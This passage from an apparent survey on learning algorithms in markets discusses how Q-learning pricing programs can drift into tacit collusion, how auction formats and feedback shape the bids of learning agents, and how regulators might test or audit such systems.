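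While both programs charge the low price, each earns 1 per round, which pulls down its estimate for that price. The estimate for the high price stays at 1.80 because neither program is using it. After round 5, each program's estimate for the low price is below 1.80, so both return to the high price at the same time. Once their estimates for the high price are back near 2, a single exploratory price cut no longer makes either program switch.

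A counterfactual program would not make this mistake. The low price earns 1 more than the high price whatever the rival charges, so the gap between the program's estimates would approach 1 in favour of the low price.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza call the pattern "spontaneous coupling" and argue that it can support both price fixing and market splitting, and that it hardly depends on firms monitoring one another. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they later proved that coupling occurs when both programs explore at the same moderate rate. The 2023 paper relies on simulations for programs that explore at different rates.

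### Staggered price changes

The return to the high price in round 6 happens only because both programs change price together. Suppose program 2 can't change its price yet. Program 1 then charges the high price alone and earns nothing, so its estimate for that price falls from 1.80 to 1.62. Its estimate for the low price, 1.74, is now higher again, so it returns to the low price at its next chance. The same happens to program 2 when its turn comes. The estimates for the high price keep falling, while those for the low price can never drop below 1, the lowest profit that price can earn. Once both estimates for the high price are below 1, neither program will choose that price except by exploring.

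Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested this in the market with a competitive price of 1.47. Their firms change prices at random moments, and when one firm changes its price, the other changes its own at the same moment with probability q. Price changes therefore range from completely staggered at q = 0 to all simultaneous at q = 1.

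Programs without memory lost nearly all their extra profit as q approached 0. In a separate experiment, Conjeaud and colleagues had two such programs update simultaneously 100,000 times, and the programs repeatedly returned to high prices. When the updates were then staggered, the programs' estimates fell and they eventually charged the low price most of the time.

The results for programs with memory depended on what they observed about the rival's price. When a program observed only the average price its rival had charged since the program's own last change, collusion was weak at low q, with profits barely above those of programs choosing at random. When it observed the rival's current price, the index stayed very high even at q = 0, and the programs still punished price cuts. Such a program can respond to a cut the next time it changes its own price, so punishment doesn't require both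 programs to act at once. These comparisons rest on only ten runs for each value of q, but the difference between the two kinds of program was large.

Conjeaud and colleagues connect their results to two policies for petrol stations. Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, which began in 2001, requires stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Its effect has long been disputed, but the researchers report that most academic work finds higher prices and tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement). Germany created a public price register without requiring simultaneous price changes, and the researchers cite evidence that it increased competition.

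The comparison supports their advice not to make prices public while also requiring sellers to change them simultaneously. But the two schemes differ in many other ways, and people set many of the prices in the studies, so the comparison doesn't show that staggering alone protects drivers. Germany's register also makes current prices visible, and the simulated programs kept colluding under that condition. Asker and colleagues cite a study in which German stations' apparent adoption of pricing algorithms coincided with margins rising by up to 38%.

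### When every long-run outcome is collusive

Simulations can't establish that collusion will occur in markets that weren't simulated. Wang and Wu's belief-testing rule favours equilibria that are good for the worst-off player, and they prove a general result for firms that choose how much to produce and all use this rule.

In the earlier market with a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂, each firm earns 11.1 at the competitive output of 10/3 and 12.5 if both produce 2.5. A firm that cheats by producing 3.75 earns 14.1 in that round, about 1.56 more than it would by cooperating. If both firms then produce 10/3 for two rounds before cooperating again, the cheater loses 1.39 in each. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if the firms remember two rounds and give next round's profit a weight above about 0.67. Producing 10/3 in every round is also an equilibrium, but the learning rule favours the cooperative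 one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than a strict competitive equilibrium does.
- The firms value the future enough, remember enough rounds and observe one another's outputs with little noise.
- All firms use the same exploration function, so that equal expected profits lead to equal exploration.
- The learning parameters are suitable, and exploration and testing errors become extremely rare.

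Under these conditions, every firm earns more in every stochastically stable state than the least profitable firm would earn at the competitive equilibrium. If the firms differ, one that would earn a high profit under competition could still earn less than that. If the firms are identical and producing equal amounts maximises their combined profit, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

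Longer memory can't lower the expected profit of the worst-off firm in the selected equilibrium, though it may leave it unchanged. Firms that remember three rounds can follow any strategy available to firms that remember two by ignoring the oldest round. They therefore have all the same equilibria to choose from, and perhaps some better ones. Actual profit could still fall slightly, because the rule tolerates small errors in the firms' beliefs.

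Few real markets are likely to meet the conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable." The firms need a model of the market, learning epochs that start and stop together, and repeated restarts to test what rivals do in the opening rounds. The number of possible histories also grows quickly, from 10,000 for two rounds to a million for three if two firms have ten outputs each. The theorem describes only the limit as exploration vanishes, and even the guarantee for one-shot games needed extremely long epochs.

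### The case against expecting algorithmic collusion

Q-learning programs may take far too long to learn to collude in a real market. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would be nearly ten months if firms changed prices every 30 seconds, 97 years if they changed them hourly, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them daily, as under FuelWatch. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in simulations before using them.

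Training helps less if the program faces a rival it wasn't trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level.

Asker and colleagues found a similar drop, but prices stayed above the competitive level, which was between 2 and 2.57 in their market. Own-action programs charged 9.08 on average with the partners they had trained with, but the market price averaged 4.7 when they had stopped learning and were matched with unfamiliar programs. For counterfactual programs, the average fell from 3.91 to 3.1. When own-action programs kept learning, the average over their first 10,000 rounds with unfamiliar programs was between 4.8 and 6.3, depending on the test.

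Other critics, including Abada and Lambin, as cited by Conjeaud and colleagues, attribute the high prices to too little exploration. Conjeaud and colleagues also cite Epivent and Lambin, who question the evidence that the programs punish price cuts. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs cut their prices after a rival raised its price as well as after a rival cut it, even when they had learned prices below the competitive level. A price war after one program is forced to cut its price is therefore weak evidence by itself that the programs have learned to deter cheating.

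In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, however, more exploration made the programs more likely to play best responses to each other, and the index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the step size was small. Too little exploration is therefore a better explanation for the stuck prices of own-action programs than for these results. But Calvano and colleagues' programs eventually stopped exploring, which a real firm might not be able to do if its market keeps changing.

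Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, object that most studies give both firms the same settings. They instead let each firm choose its pricing program's step size, exploration rate and weight on future profits to maximise the program's average profit over 40,000 rounds. They simulated all one million pairs of settings and found one equilibrium in the firms' choices of settings, in which prices fluctuate and are only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that strong collusion requires someone to choose the programs' settings jointly.

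Asker and colleagues reached a different conclusion when owners chose between own-action and counterfactual updating. The average price was about 8.1 if both chose own-action updating and 2.13 otherwise. Own-action updating is therefore never worse for an owner, whichever rule the other chooses, and both choosing it is an equilibrium. Asker and colleagues compared the programs' final prices, while Carissimo and colleagues counted profits during learning, when exploration lowers them. An owner who can train a program in advance may care mostly about the final price, but only if the rival it later meets behaves like the one in training.

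Given these objections, separately designed Q-learning programs are unlikely to collude strongly soon after release. The risk is greater if one supplier provides programs to competing firms, because it can choose their settings jointly and train them against each other. Better algorithms could raise or lower this risk. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work in which more advanced learners earned more than Q-learning without colluding. However, language models may need much less practice to set prices.

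### Restrictions on timing, data and software

A platform through which firms submit price changes could add random delays so that the changes rarely coincide. This should disrupt coupling between programs without memory, but it would also slow responses to changes in demand or stock. The delays would do little against programs that can see the rival's current price.

Restricting data is therefore the more promising approach where it is practical. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms give sellers averages over time instead of their rivals' current prices. They also suggest regulating how firms collect data from one another's websites, because customers need to see current prices and a program can usually collect whatever customers can see.

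Wang and Wu's theorem implies that limiting memory can reduce collusion, or at least not increase it, among firms that use their rule. Simulations by Asker and colleagues suggest that the limit would barely affect own-action programs that ignore future profits, which overcharge even without memory.

Regulators could require a pricing program to estimate what other prices would have earned. Asker and colleagues regard a demand model as one sign of a pro-competitive design. Regulators would also have to check how much weight the program gives to future profits, because programs that made these estimates but gave weight to future profits settled well above the competitive price. Firms may resist this requirement, since a program that learns only from the prices it charged can be more profitable. Checking compliance would probably require access to the code, or tests of how the program responds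 to different inputs. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can run a suspect program in a simulated copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager.

Antitrust law in most countries is poorly suited to this problem because, as Carissimo and colleagues explain, it generally prohibits agreements between competitors but not high prices that firms sustain only by reacting to each other. They quote a 1988 US appeals court decision, which held that such pricing is undesirable but that courts could hardly devise an enforceable remedy. Conjeaud and colleagues note that legal scholars have reached the same conclusion about autonomous programs under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law in the United States. But an agreement between designers to synchronise their programs' price changes would fall under the Act.

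California's Assembly Bill 325, which the governor signed in October 2025, bans the use or distribution of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The ban applies only when there is an agreement, so it doesn't cover separate programs that learn on their own to keep prices high.

Some legal scholars have proposed banning programs that base prices on rivals' past prices. Carissimo and colleagues consider such a ban unrealistic and possibly harmful, and would instead ask whether the owners chose their settings competitively or jointly. Their test would catch a supplier that tunes competing firms' programs together, but not two owners who each choose own-action updating because it is individually better for them, even though their customers could pay almost as much as under a monopoly.

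## Choosing auction and exchange rules for learning traders

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the highest losing bid. Under standard assumptions, the two formats raise the same average revenue in equilibrium. But when learning programs bid, one format can raise several times as much as the other, and which one raises more depends on how the programs learn.

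### Q-learners in two auction formats

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learning programs bidding in first-price and second-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each. The programs chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and a coin toss settled ties. They used own-action updating, which revises only the value of the bid just made. They had no memory of past rounds and discounted future profits by a factor of 0.99 per round. Each format was run 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The programs ended up bidding 0.95 in the second-price auctions but settled on a wide range of lower bids in the first-price auctions, where revenue averaged 0.24.

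Equilibrium analysis does not predict this gap. In a single auction of either format, it is a strict equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0.95. Both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction, because a bidder who alone raises their bid to 0.95 still earns 0.05. If bidders can punish each other in later rounds, they can sustain the lowest bid when they give the next round a weight above 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price one. They can also collude by taking turns to win, which requires a weight of 0.63 in the first-price auction but only 0.03 in the second-price one. By that measure, the second-price auction is more vulnerable to collusion.

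The gap comes from what happens after the two programs stop bidding the same amount. Suppose both bid 0.30 and earn 0.35 each on average. In the first-price auction, a program that tries higher bids learns that a bid of 0.35 is the best of them, earning 0.65, while a bid of 0.80 earns only 0.20. The other program now loses every round and starts trying other bids. The two are likely to meet again at 0.35, where each earns only 0.325 on average. That is less than they remember earning at 0.30, so both may drift back down. The same coupling kept pricing programs at high prices. In the second-price auction, any bid above 0.30 wins and pays 0.30, so the winner has no reason to stay close to its rival's bid. The programs meet again at higher bids and work their way up to 0.95.

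Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the gap. It was the same when programs could explore only neighbouring bids, so it is not caused by profitable deviations being harder to find in a first-price auction. When both formats started at low bids and the programs explored enough, bids rose to the maximum in the second-price auction and stayed low in the first-price auction. Adding an artificial pull towards low bids lowered bids in the second-price auction too.

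Better feedback nearly eliminates the gap. When Google moved its display-ad auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, which makes counterfactual updating possible. In 500 first-price runs, programs that updated this way ended up bidding about 0.90. After a move from 0.30 to 0.35, the feedback shows that 0.30 would now lose, so each program's estimate for 0.30 falls and the pair doesn't return to that bid.

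Adding a third bidder helped less reliably. It made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the programs gave future profits a weight of 0.999. A reserve price (a minimum bid) of 0.20 removed the lowest outcomes and raised the rest.

All of this evidence comes from one kind of program. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the revenue gap to specific implementations of identical Q-learners. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) argues that the main bidding systems on large ad platforms mostly decide how to spread a budget over many auctions, which is a different problem.

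### Bidders that track average payoffs

Mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff is clearly behind, act differently. Take two bidders who each value an item at 4 and can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3 in a first-price auction:

| Own bid | Other bids 0 | Other bids 1 | Other bids 2 | Other bids 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
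| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A bid of 1 is never worse than 0 and sometimes better, so both bidders abandon 0. Once neither bids 0, a bid of 2 beats 1 in the same way. That leaves two equilibria, with both bidding 2 or both bidding 3.

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,000 runs of this game with each of two learning rules. Epsilon-greedy bidders, whose exploration rate fell over time, ended up bidding 2 in 868 runs and 3 in the other 132. Multiplicative-weights bidders ended up bidding 3 in every run.

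The payoff table suggests why. Bids of 2 and 3 earn the same against a bid of 2, so which earns more on average depends on the opponent's other bids. A bid of 2 earns 1 more than a bid of 3 against 0 or 1, and 0.5 less against 3. Epsilon-greedy bidders explore all four bids equally often, so 2 earns more on average once both mostly bid 2. Under multiplicative weights, bids of 0 and 1 die out while 3 is still common, so 3 comes to earn more than 2.

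In general, let v be the highest value and let bids move in steps of 1. Deng and colleagues prove that three or more bidders with value v all settle at v − 1. In the example, if two others bid 2, a third bidder earns 0.67 by matching them and 1 by bidding 3, so the lower equilibrium disappears. Two such bidders settle at v − 1 or v − 2, meaning that the fraction of rounds they spend there approaches 1. If only one bidder has the highest value, play may never settle. With values of 8 and 6, epsilon-greedy bidders kept switching bids over 20,000 rounds, one between 5 and 6 and the other between 3 and 5.

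With one-cent bid steps, the two equilibria differ by only a cent. The Q-learners in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction ended up bidding far below both. They were not mean-based, because each learner updated only its estimate for the bid it had just made and kept old estimates for bids it had abandoned.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports the opposite ranking of the two formats when bidders value the item differently. Two multiplicative-weights agents have values of 1 and 0.5. In the second-price auction, the higher-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. The other agent then earns zero whatever it bids, so its bid probabilities stop changing while still spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would pay under truthful bidding.

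In the first-price auction, the winner has a reason to lower its bid. If the bid drops below 0.5, the other agent can win at a profit, so that agent keeps bidding close to its value. The price in the simulation approached 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the play of two mean-based, no-regret agents converges in this format, the agent with the higher value wins and pays approximately the lower value, but they don't prove that play converges.

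| Bidders | Values | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learners, own payoff only | 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Q-learners told the lowest winning bid | 1 and 1 | About 0.90 | Not tested |
| Multiplicative weights | 1 and 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.27 |

Kolumbus and Nisan cite a proof that bidders in a second-price auction learn to bid truthfully if they all start with a long phase of random bidding. Without that phase, owners can gain by exaggerating their values to their own agents. They have no reason to do this in a first-price auction.

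The first-price rule also has problems when a seller offers several items. In an auction of two ad slots, where one slot got half the clicks of the other, the bids of two equal multiplicative-weights agents never settled. The seller received 31% of the total value, slightly below the 33% at the Nash equilibrium.

### Autobidders with spending targets

Many advertisers give their bidding program a target, such as paying at most $2 per purchase, and the program buys as much as it can within that limit. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, model such programs in second-price auctions. After rescaling, the target requires that payments not exceed the value won. Each program bids m times its value for every item, and adjusts this multiplier by

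ṁ = value won − payments.

Suppose bidder A values two items at 2 and 1, and bidder B values them at 1 and 2. While each wins its favourite, A pays B's multiplier and B pays A's, so A's multiplier changes at the rate 2 − m_B and B's at the rate 2 − m_A. Both multipliers can stay at 2, but any gap between them grows at a rate proportional to its size. If A's multiplier starts slightly higher, it ends at about 2 and B's at 1, and A wins both items, paying 3 for items worth 3 to it. The total value would be 4 if each bidder won its favourite.

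With two bidders, the multipliers always settle if they stay bounded and the values have a smooth distribution. Three bidders can cycle. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, bidder 1's bids raise the price bidder 2 pays, bidder 2's bids raise bidder 3's price, and bidder 3's bids raise bidder 1's price. When bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 overspends and cuts back. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which forces bidder 1 to cut back, and the same changes follow in the opposite direction. A simulated ring of five bidders also cycled, while a ring of four settled with alternating high and low multipliers. Which bidders had the high ones depended on the starting point.

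*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that these systems can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction becomes impossible. Its main construction chooses items and reserve prices so that the multipliers behave like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit that is a standard example of chaos. The construction works in continuous time, so small steps alone cannot rule out chaos. Because it is so elaborate, it is weak evidence that ordinary ad markets are chaotic. A market with two bidders and two items can also be chaotic, but only if the steps are large.

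Unsettled bids are not always harmful. Each program still meets its spending target on average over time if its multiplier stays bounded. Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that, under closely related rules, a standard measure of total value is at least half the best possible, whether or not bids settle.

The auction format also affects stability. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that in a pure first-price auction, every multiplier converges to 1 in any market that fits their smooth model. They also simulated one market in which the winner paid a weighted average of its own bid and the highest losing bid. The multipliers settled when the weight on the losing bid was below about 0.85. However, multiplying all values by the same number is not necessarily the best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might switch to programs that behave differently.

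### Price adjustment by excess demand

In an exchange, traders buy and sell several goods at common prices. In the classical account, these prices reach equilibrium through a rule called tâtonnement. Each good's price rises in proportion to its excess demand, the amount traders want minus the amount available, and falls when excess demand is negative.

Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that this process may never settle. His example has three traders and three goods. Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. Trader 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and trader 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Trader 1 can afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units of each good it wants, so excess demand for good 1 is

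p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − 1,

and the other two follow the same pattern. All three are zero only when the prices are equal.

At prices of 2, 1 and 1, the excess demands are 0, 1/6 and −1/6, so the price of good 2 rises and the price of good 3 falls. In continuous time, the adjustment keeps the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices constant, here at 6 and 2. Equal prices with the same sum of squares would have a product of 2.83, so the prices never reach the equilibrium, where they would be equal, and instead circle it forever.

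The cycle depends on where traders get their money. In Scarf's example, a higher price for good 1 makes trader 1 richer. If each trader instead arrives with 1 unit of money and an outside seller supplies one unit of each good, trader 1 buys 1/(p₁ + p₂) of each good it wants. The excess demands are then the slopes of a single function,

ln(p₁ + p₂) + ln(p₂ + p₃) + ln(p₃ + p₁) − p₁ − p₂ − p₃,

which has one peak, where every price is 1. Price adjustment climbs to that peak from any positive starting prices. Economists call an exchange in which buyers have fixed budgets a Fisher market.

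### Gradient ascent and proportional response

The update rule matters in production too. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, compare two rules for economies such as blockchain mining, where many firms spend money to win shares of a reward. With a single reward worth 1, a firm that produces x out of a total output of X earns x/X − αx, where α is the cost per unit. Gradient ascent changes its output by

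x ← x + η[(X − x)/X² − α].

For n identical firms with equal outputs, this rule is provably chaotic when the step size η is at least 3(n − 1)/(n²α²). With two firms and α = 1, that threshold is 0.75. At η = 0.8, a starting output of 0.300 leads to 0.73 after ten rounds, while a starting output of 0.301 leads to 1.40. The equilibrium output is 0.25.

The threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of firms, so a step size that is safe with ten firms can cause chaos with a thousand. But each firm's equilibrium output shrinks at the same rate. At the threshold, a firm that saw no revenue from extra output would cut production by three times its equilibrium level in one round. Firms can easily avoid steps this large by scaling their steps to their own size. With steps below two-thirds of the threshold, outputs that start close enough to the equilibrium return to it.

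Under proportional response, a firm divides its spending among goods according to what each good returned in the last round. If good j returned r_j, the total return was S and the firm has capital K, its new spending on good j is

b_j ← min(K, S) × r_j/S.

If a firm has 10 to spend and got back 9 from one good and 3 from another, it next spends 7.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second. Cheung and colleagues prove that this rule converges to the set of market equilibria as long as every firm starts by spending something on every good. The rule has no step size to set. *Universal Growth in Production Economies* (2018) proves a related result for economies that reinvest what they produce. If some central plan could make such an economy grow without limit, bidding in proportion to past production will too.

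The gradient firms account for how their own output affects the price, whereas the convergence proof for proportional response assumes a Fisher market, in which each firm takes prices as given. This assumption is reasonable if every firm's capital is small compared with the total spending on each good. In that case, the market equilibrium is usually also close to a Nash equilibrium.

With two large firms, the assumption fails badly. If both have ample capital, proportional response leads each to spend its entire revenue of 0.5 and earn no profit, whereas each would earn 0.25 at the Nash equilibrium. Either owner could gain by switching to a rule that produces less. With 100 firms, each firm's Nash profit is only 0.0001, so an owner has little reason to switch.

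### Conditions under which gradient learners settle

*Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) identifies a class of games in which gradient learners behave well. In these games, each player's profit is the sum of a term that depends only on its own action and payments to or from each other player, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player's profit is strictly concave in its own action, gradient ascent in continuous time converges to a Nash equilibrium, even if some players learn faster than others.

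For example, suppose player 1 earns xy − 0.05x² and player 2 earns −xy − 0.05y², where xy is a payment from player 2 to player 1. When we add up the changes in x² and y², the payment terms cancel, and the distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) shrinks by 10% per unit of time. If both players receive xy instead, these terms don't cancel, and both actions grow without limit from (1, 1). In discrete time, even the first game moves away from equilibrium if the step size is above about 0.2.

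Few exchanges meet this condition exactly, because a trade usually benefits both sides. Balduzzi and colleagues note that people typically buy goods they value more than the price.

The survey by Bichler and colleagues gives a test that applies to auctions. A pure equilibrium passes if, at every other combination of actions, the amounts each player would gain by moving alone to its equilibrium action add up to a positive total. No-regret learners of the type the survey studies, which include gradient learners, then reach that equilibrium from any start.

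In the two-bidder example with values of 4, both bidding 3 passes this test under second-price rules. Moving up to 3 never lowers a bidder's payoff, and whenever the two are not both at 3, at least one of them gains by moving there. Under first-price rules it fails, because two bidders at 0 earn 2 each, and either would earn only 1 by moving alone to 3. Learners can still reach an equilibrium that fails the test, as the multiplicative-weights bidders did when they reached 3.

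If the values are 4 and 2, the second-price auction has no strict equilibrium, because a bidder who is certain to lose is indifferent among its bids. The auction therefore cannot pass the test, which helps explain why the second-price format did well with equal values and badly with unequal ones.

### What a market designer can change

A first-price auction that tells bidders the lowest winning bid performed best overall in these studies. Q-learners bid about 0.90 in it, multiplicative-weights bidders with different values paid about the second-highest value, and autobidders that scale their bids settled under first-price rules. A second-price auction did better only with Q-learners that lacked this feedback. When the two formats were mixed, putting more weight on the losing bid raised Q-learners' bids but destabilised the autobidders.

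Feedback is easy to provide, and evidence from pricing supports it. Pricing programs that ignored future profits also competed harder when they could evaluate every price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders with memory could use the same information to collude, such as by taking turns to win. They did not simulate such bidders, so a platform that publishes winning bids should check whether the same few bidders keep alternating.

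Smaller bid increments reduce the difference in revenue between neighbouring equilibria. When two bidders each value an item at $4, the seller gets $2 or $3 with a $1 increment, and $3.98 or $3.99 with a one-cent increment. The drawback is that bidders may take longer to settle. Deng and colleagues' upper bound on this time grows exponentially with the number of increments, although bidders in their simulations settled much faster.

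The evidence is weakest for speed limits. The chaos results for two autobidders and for gradient-learning firms require large steps, which suggests capping how far a bid or an output can move in one round. For identical firms under gradient ascent, every step points towards the equilibrium, so a 5% cap would eventually keep output within about 5% of it, even if output never settled. But larger autobidding markets can be chaotic however small the steps are. None of these studies tests frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together, so a designer considering such an auction would have to simulate the actual traders first.

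## Testing which equilibrium a real system reaches

A prediction about where agents will settle depends on details that an analyst can easily get wrong, such as the agents' true exploration rate. To check it, someone has to run the agents, or copies of them, many times and record where each run ends. A basic test has five steps:

1. List the outcomes the agents could reach, including cycles and outcomes that are not equilibria.
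2. For each outcome, choose a measurement that distinguishes it from the others, and fix the cut-offs before the first run.
3. Run the agents from many starting points with different random seeds, and record each run's outcome separately.
4. Change the update rule and then each of its settings, one at a time, reusing the same starting points and seeds.
5. Disturb runs that have settled, and pair their agents with unfamiliar partners.

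### Telling the outcomes apart

Take two firms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where cooperating means charging a high price. Suppose the tester forces one firm to charge the low price for a single round:

| Strategy of both firms | Prices before the forced cut | Prices after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | Low | Low |
| Always cooperate (not an equilibrium) | High | High |
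| Grim trigger | High | Low from then on |
| Win-stay lose-shift | High | Low for one round, then high |

Without the forced cut, the last three rows look identical, so average prices are not enough to identify the strategies.

Profit can be even more misleading. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-firm version of the market from Calvano and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. If all four firms charge 2.71, so many customers stop buying that each firm earns about what it would at 1.33. The collusion index is about 0 at both prices, although customers pay about twice as much at 2.71. Lee therefore reports prices as well as profits, and counts markets priced above the monopoly level separately.

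Averaging across runs can hide a split between two equilibria. Suppose each player in a stag hunt earns 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. If half the pairs settle on stag and half on hare, the average payoff is 3.5, which no pair earns. A change that raises the average to 3.6 has moved only a tenth of the pairs from hare to stag. A tester should report the share of runs that reach each outcome, with a category for runs that never settle.

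The thresholds used to classify runs need checking too. Shcherbinin and colleagues counted a stag hunt run as a success if cooperation passed a threshold, then repeated the count with thresholds from 0.78 to 0.86. Opponent-aware learning kept its advantage at every threshold they tried.

### How many runs are enough

If an outcome's basin contains a share b of the starting points, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. For a 5% basin and 20 runs, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

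| Share of starts that lead to the outcome | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 25% | 0.3% | 11 |

Only separate runs count towards n. Lee ran each mix of firms 20 times, for 200 rounds each, which gives 20 observations of where that market ends up, not 4,000. The starting points should also resemble those the system will have in use. If every agent will start from the same default, a uniform sample of starting points doesn't measure how often the system reaches each equilibrium from that default.

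Comparing two update rules takes more runs than observing an outcome once. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that one rule reached stag from 27% of starts and another from 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 150 independent runs of each rule.

Running both rules from the same starting points and seeds can reduce this number considerably. Suppose that in 100 matched pairs of runs, the new rule reaches stag in 15 pairs where the old one fails, and the old rule never reaches it where the new one fails. If the rules were equally good, each of those 15 differences would be equally likely to favour either rule, and the chance of all 15 favouring the new one would be 1 in 32,768. Shcherbinin and colleagues found 72 starting points on their grid where opponent-aware learning turned failure into success, and none where it turned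 success into failure.

Changing one setting at a time shows which setting caused a difference, but it can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, when programs had memory, staggered timing disrupted their collusion only if they couldn't see the rival's current price. A tester should therefore also try combinations of settings that theory suggests may interact.

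### Disturbing a settled system

A shock test measures how firmly agents hold to an outcome. With twenty stag hunters, the tester can force k of them to hunt hare for a round, release them, and see whether the group returns to stag. Repeating this with different values of k shows how many hunters must be forced to switch before the group permanently abandons stag. If the hunters best-respond to current play, the number should be about five. If two are enough, the hunters are using some other rule, or they meet only a few neighbours.

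Shocks should also vary in length, because an agent with a long memory may ignore a single unusual round. They should go in both directions. Epivent and Lambin's pricing programs responded to price increases in the same way as to price cuts, so a test with cuts alone would have made them look as if they were punishing cheaters.

Tests with unfamiliar partners reveal habits that work only within one group. Suppose ten separate populations learn the matching game, and five settle on A and five on B. Every population coordinates perfectly within itself, but if the tester takes one agent from each and pairs them in every possible way, 25 of the 45 pairs fail to match. A tester should also let some of the new pairs keep learning, since Calvano and colleagues' programs mostly stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar partners but later learned to collude again.

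### Auditing firms from their sales data

A regulator often can't restart a firm's program or force it to change its price. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses records from the program's normal operation. It measures calibrated regret, another name for swap regret:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

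Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the firm would have sold at price p given its rivals' prices in that round. The rule σ replaces each price the firm charged with another, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". If no such rule would have raised profit noticeably, the firm was close to best-responding to the market, and Hartline and colleagues treat it as non-collusive.

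Two firms that both charge the high price in the prisoner's dilemma each earn 2, while the low price would have earned 3, so each has a regret of 1 per round. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so the risk of a price war does not reduce this regret. The audit therefore flags both firms that deter each other from cutting prices and programs that have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable, without distinguishing between them.

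Ordinary regret compares the firm only with the best single price, so it would miss some collusion. In an example from the same paper, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and matches its rival's high price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned more, so it has no ordinary regret. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its profit, so its calibrated regret is positive.

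The auditor can't observe what a firm would have sold at other prices, so the firm's program has to choose prices partly at random and log the probabilities, the price it drew and the resulting sales. The auditor divides sales at each price by the probability of charging it. If a firm charges a price in one round out of ten and sells 0.4 units when it does, the estimate is 4 in that round and 0 in the other nine, which averages to the correct 0.4. The auditor then calculates the firm's regret using the cost, within a plausible range, that makes it lowest, and adds a margin for sampling error to that regret. The firm passes if the sum is at most twice a chosen threshold r.

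With k possible prices, a highest price of P, an error probability of α and a probability of at least q for every price in every round, the number of rounds that guarantees an accurate result is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) (kP/r)² (1/q + 1)².

For ten prices up to 1, a threshold of 0.05, an error probability of 5% and q = 1%, this is about 6.8 billion rounds. A firm that changed its price every second would need more than 200 years. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use outside very fast online markets.

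*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that a firm sometimes use every price. If a firm never charges some price, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did use. Since demand doesn't rise with price, this assumption may overstate the firm's regret but can't understate it. A colluding firm therefore can't pass the audit by avoiding informative prices, though an honest firm might still fail.

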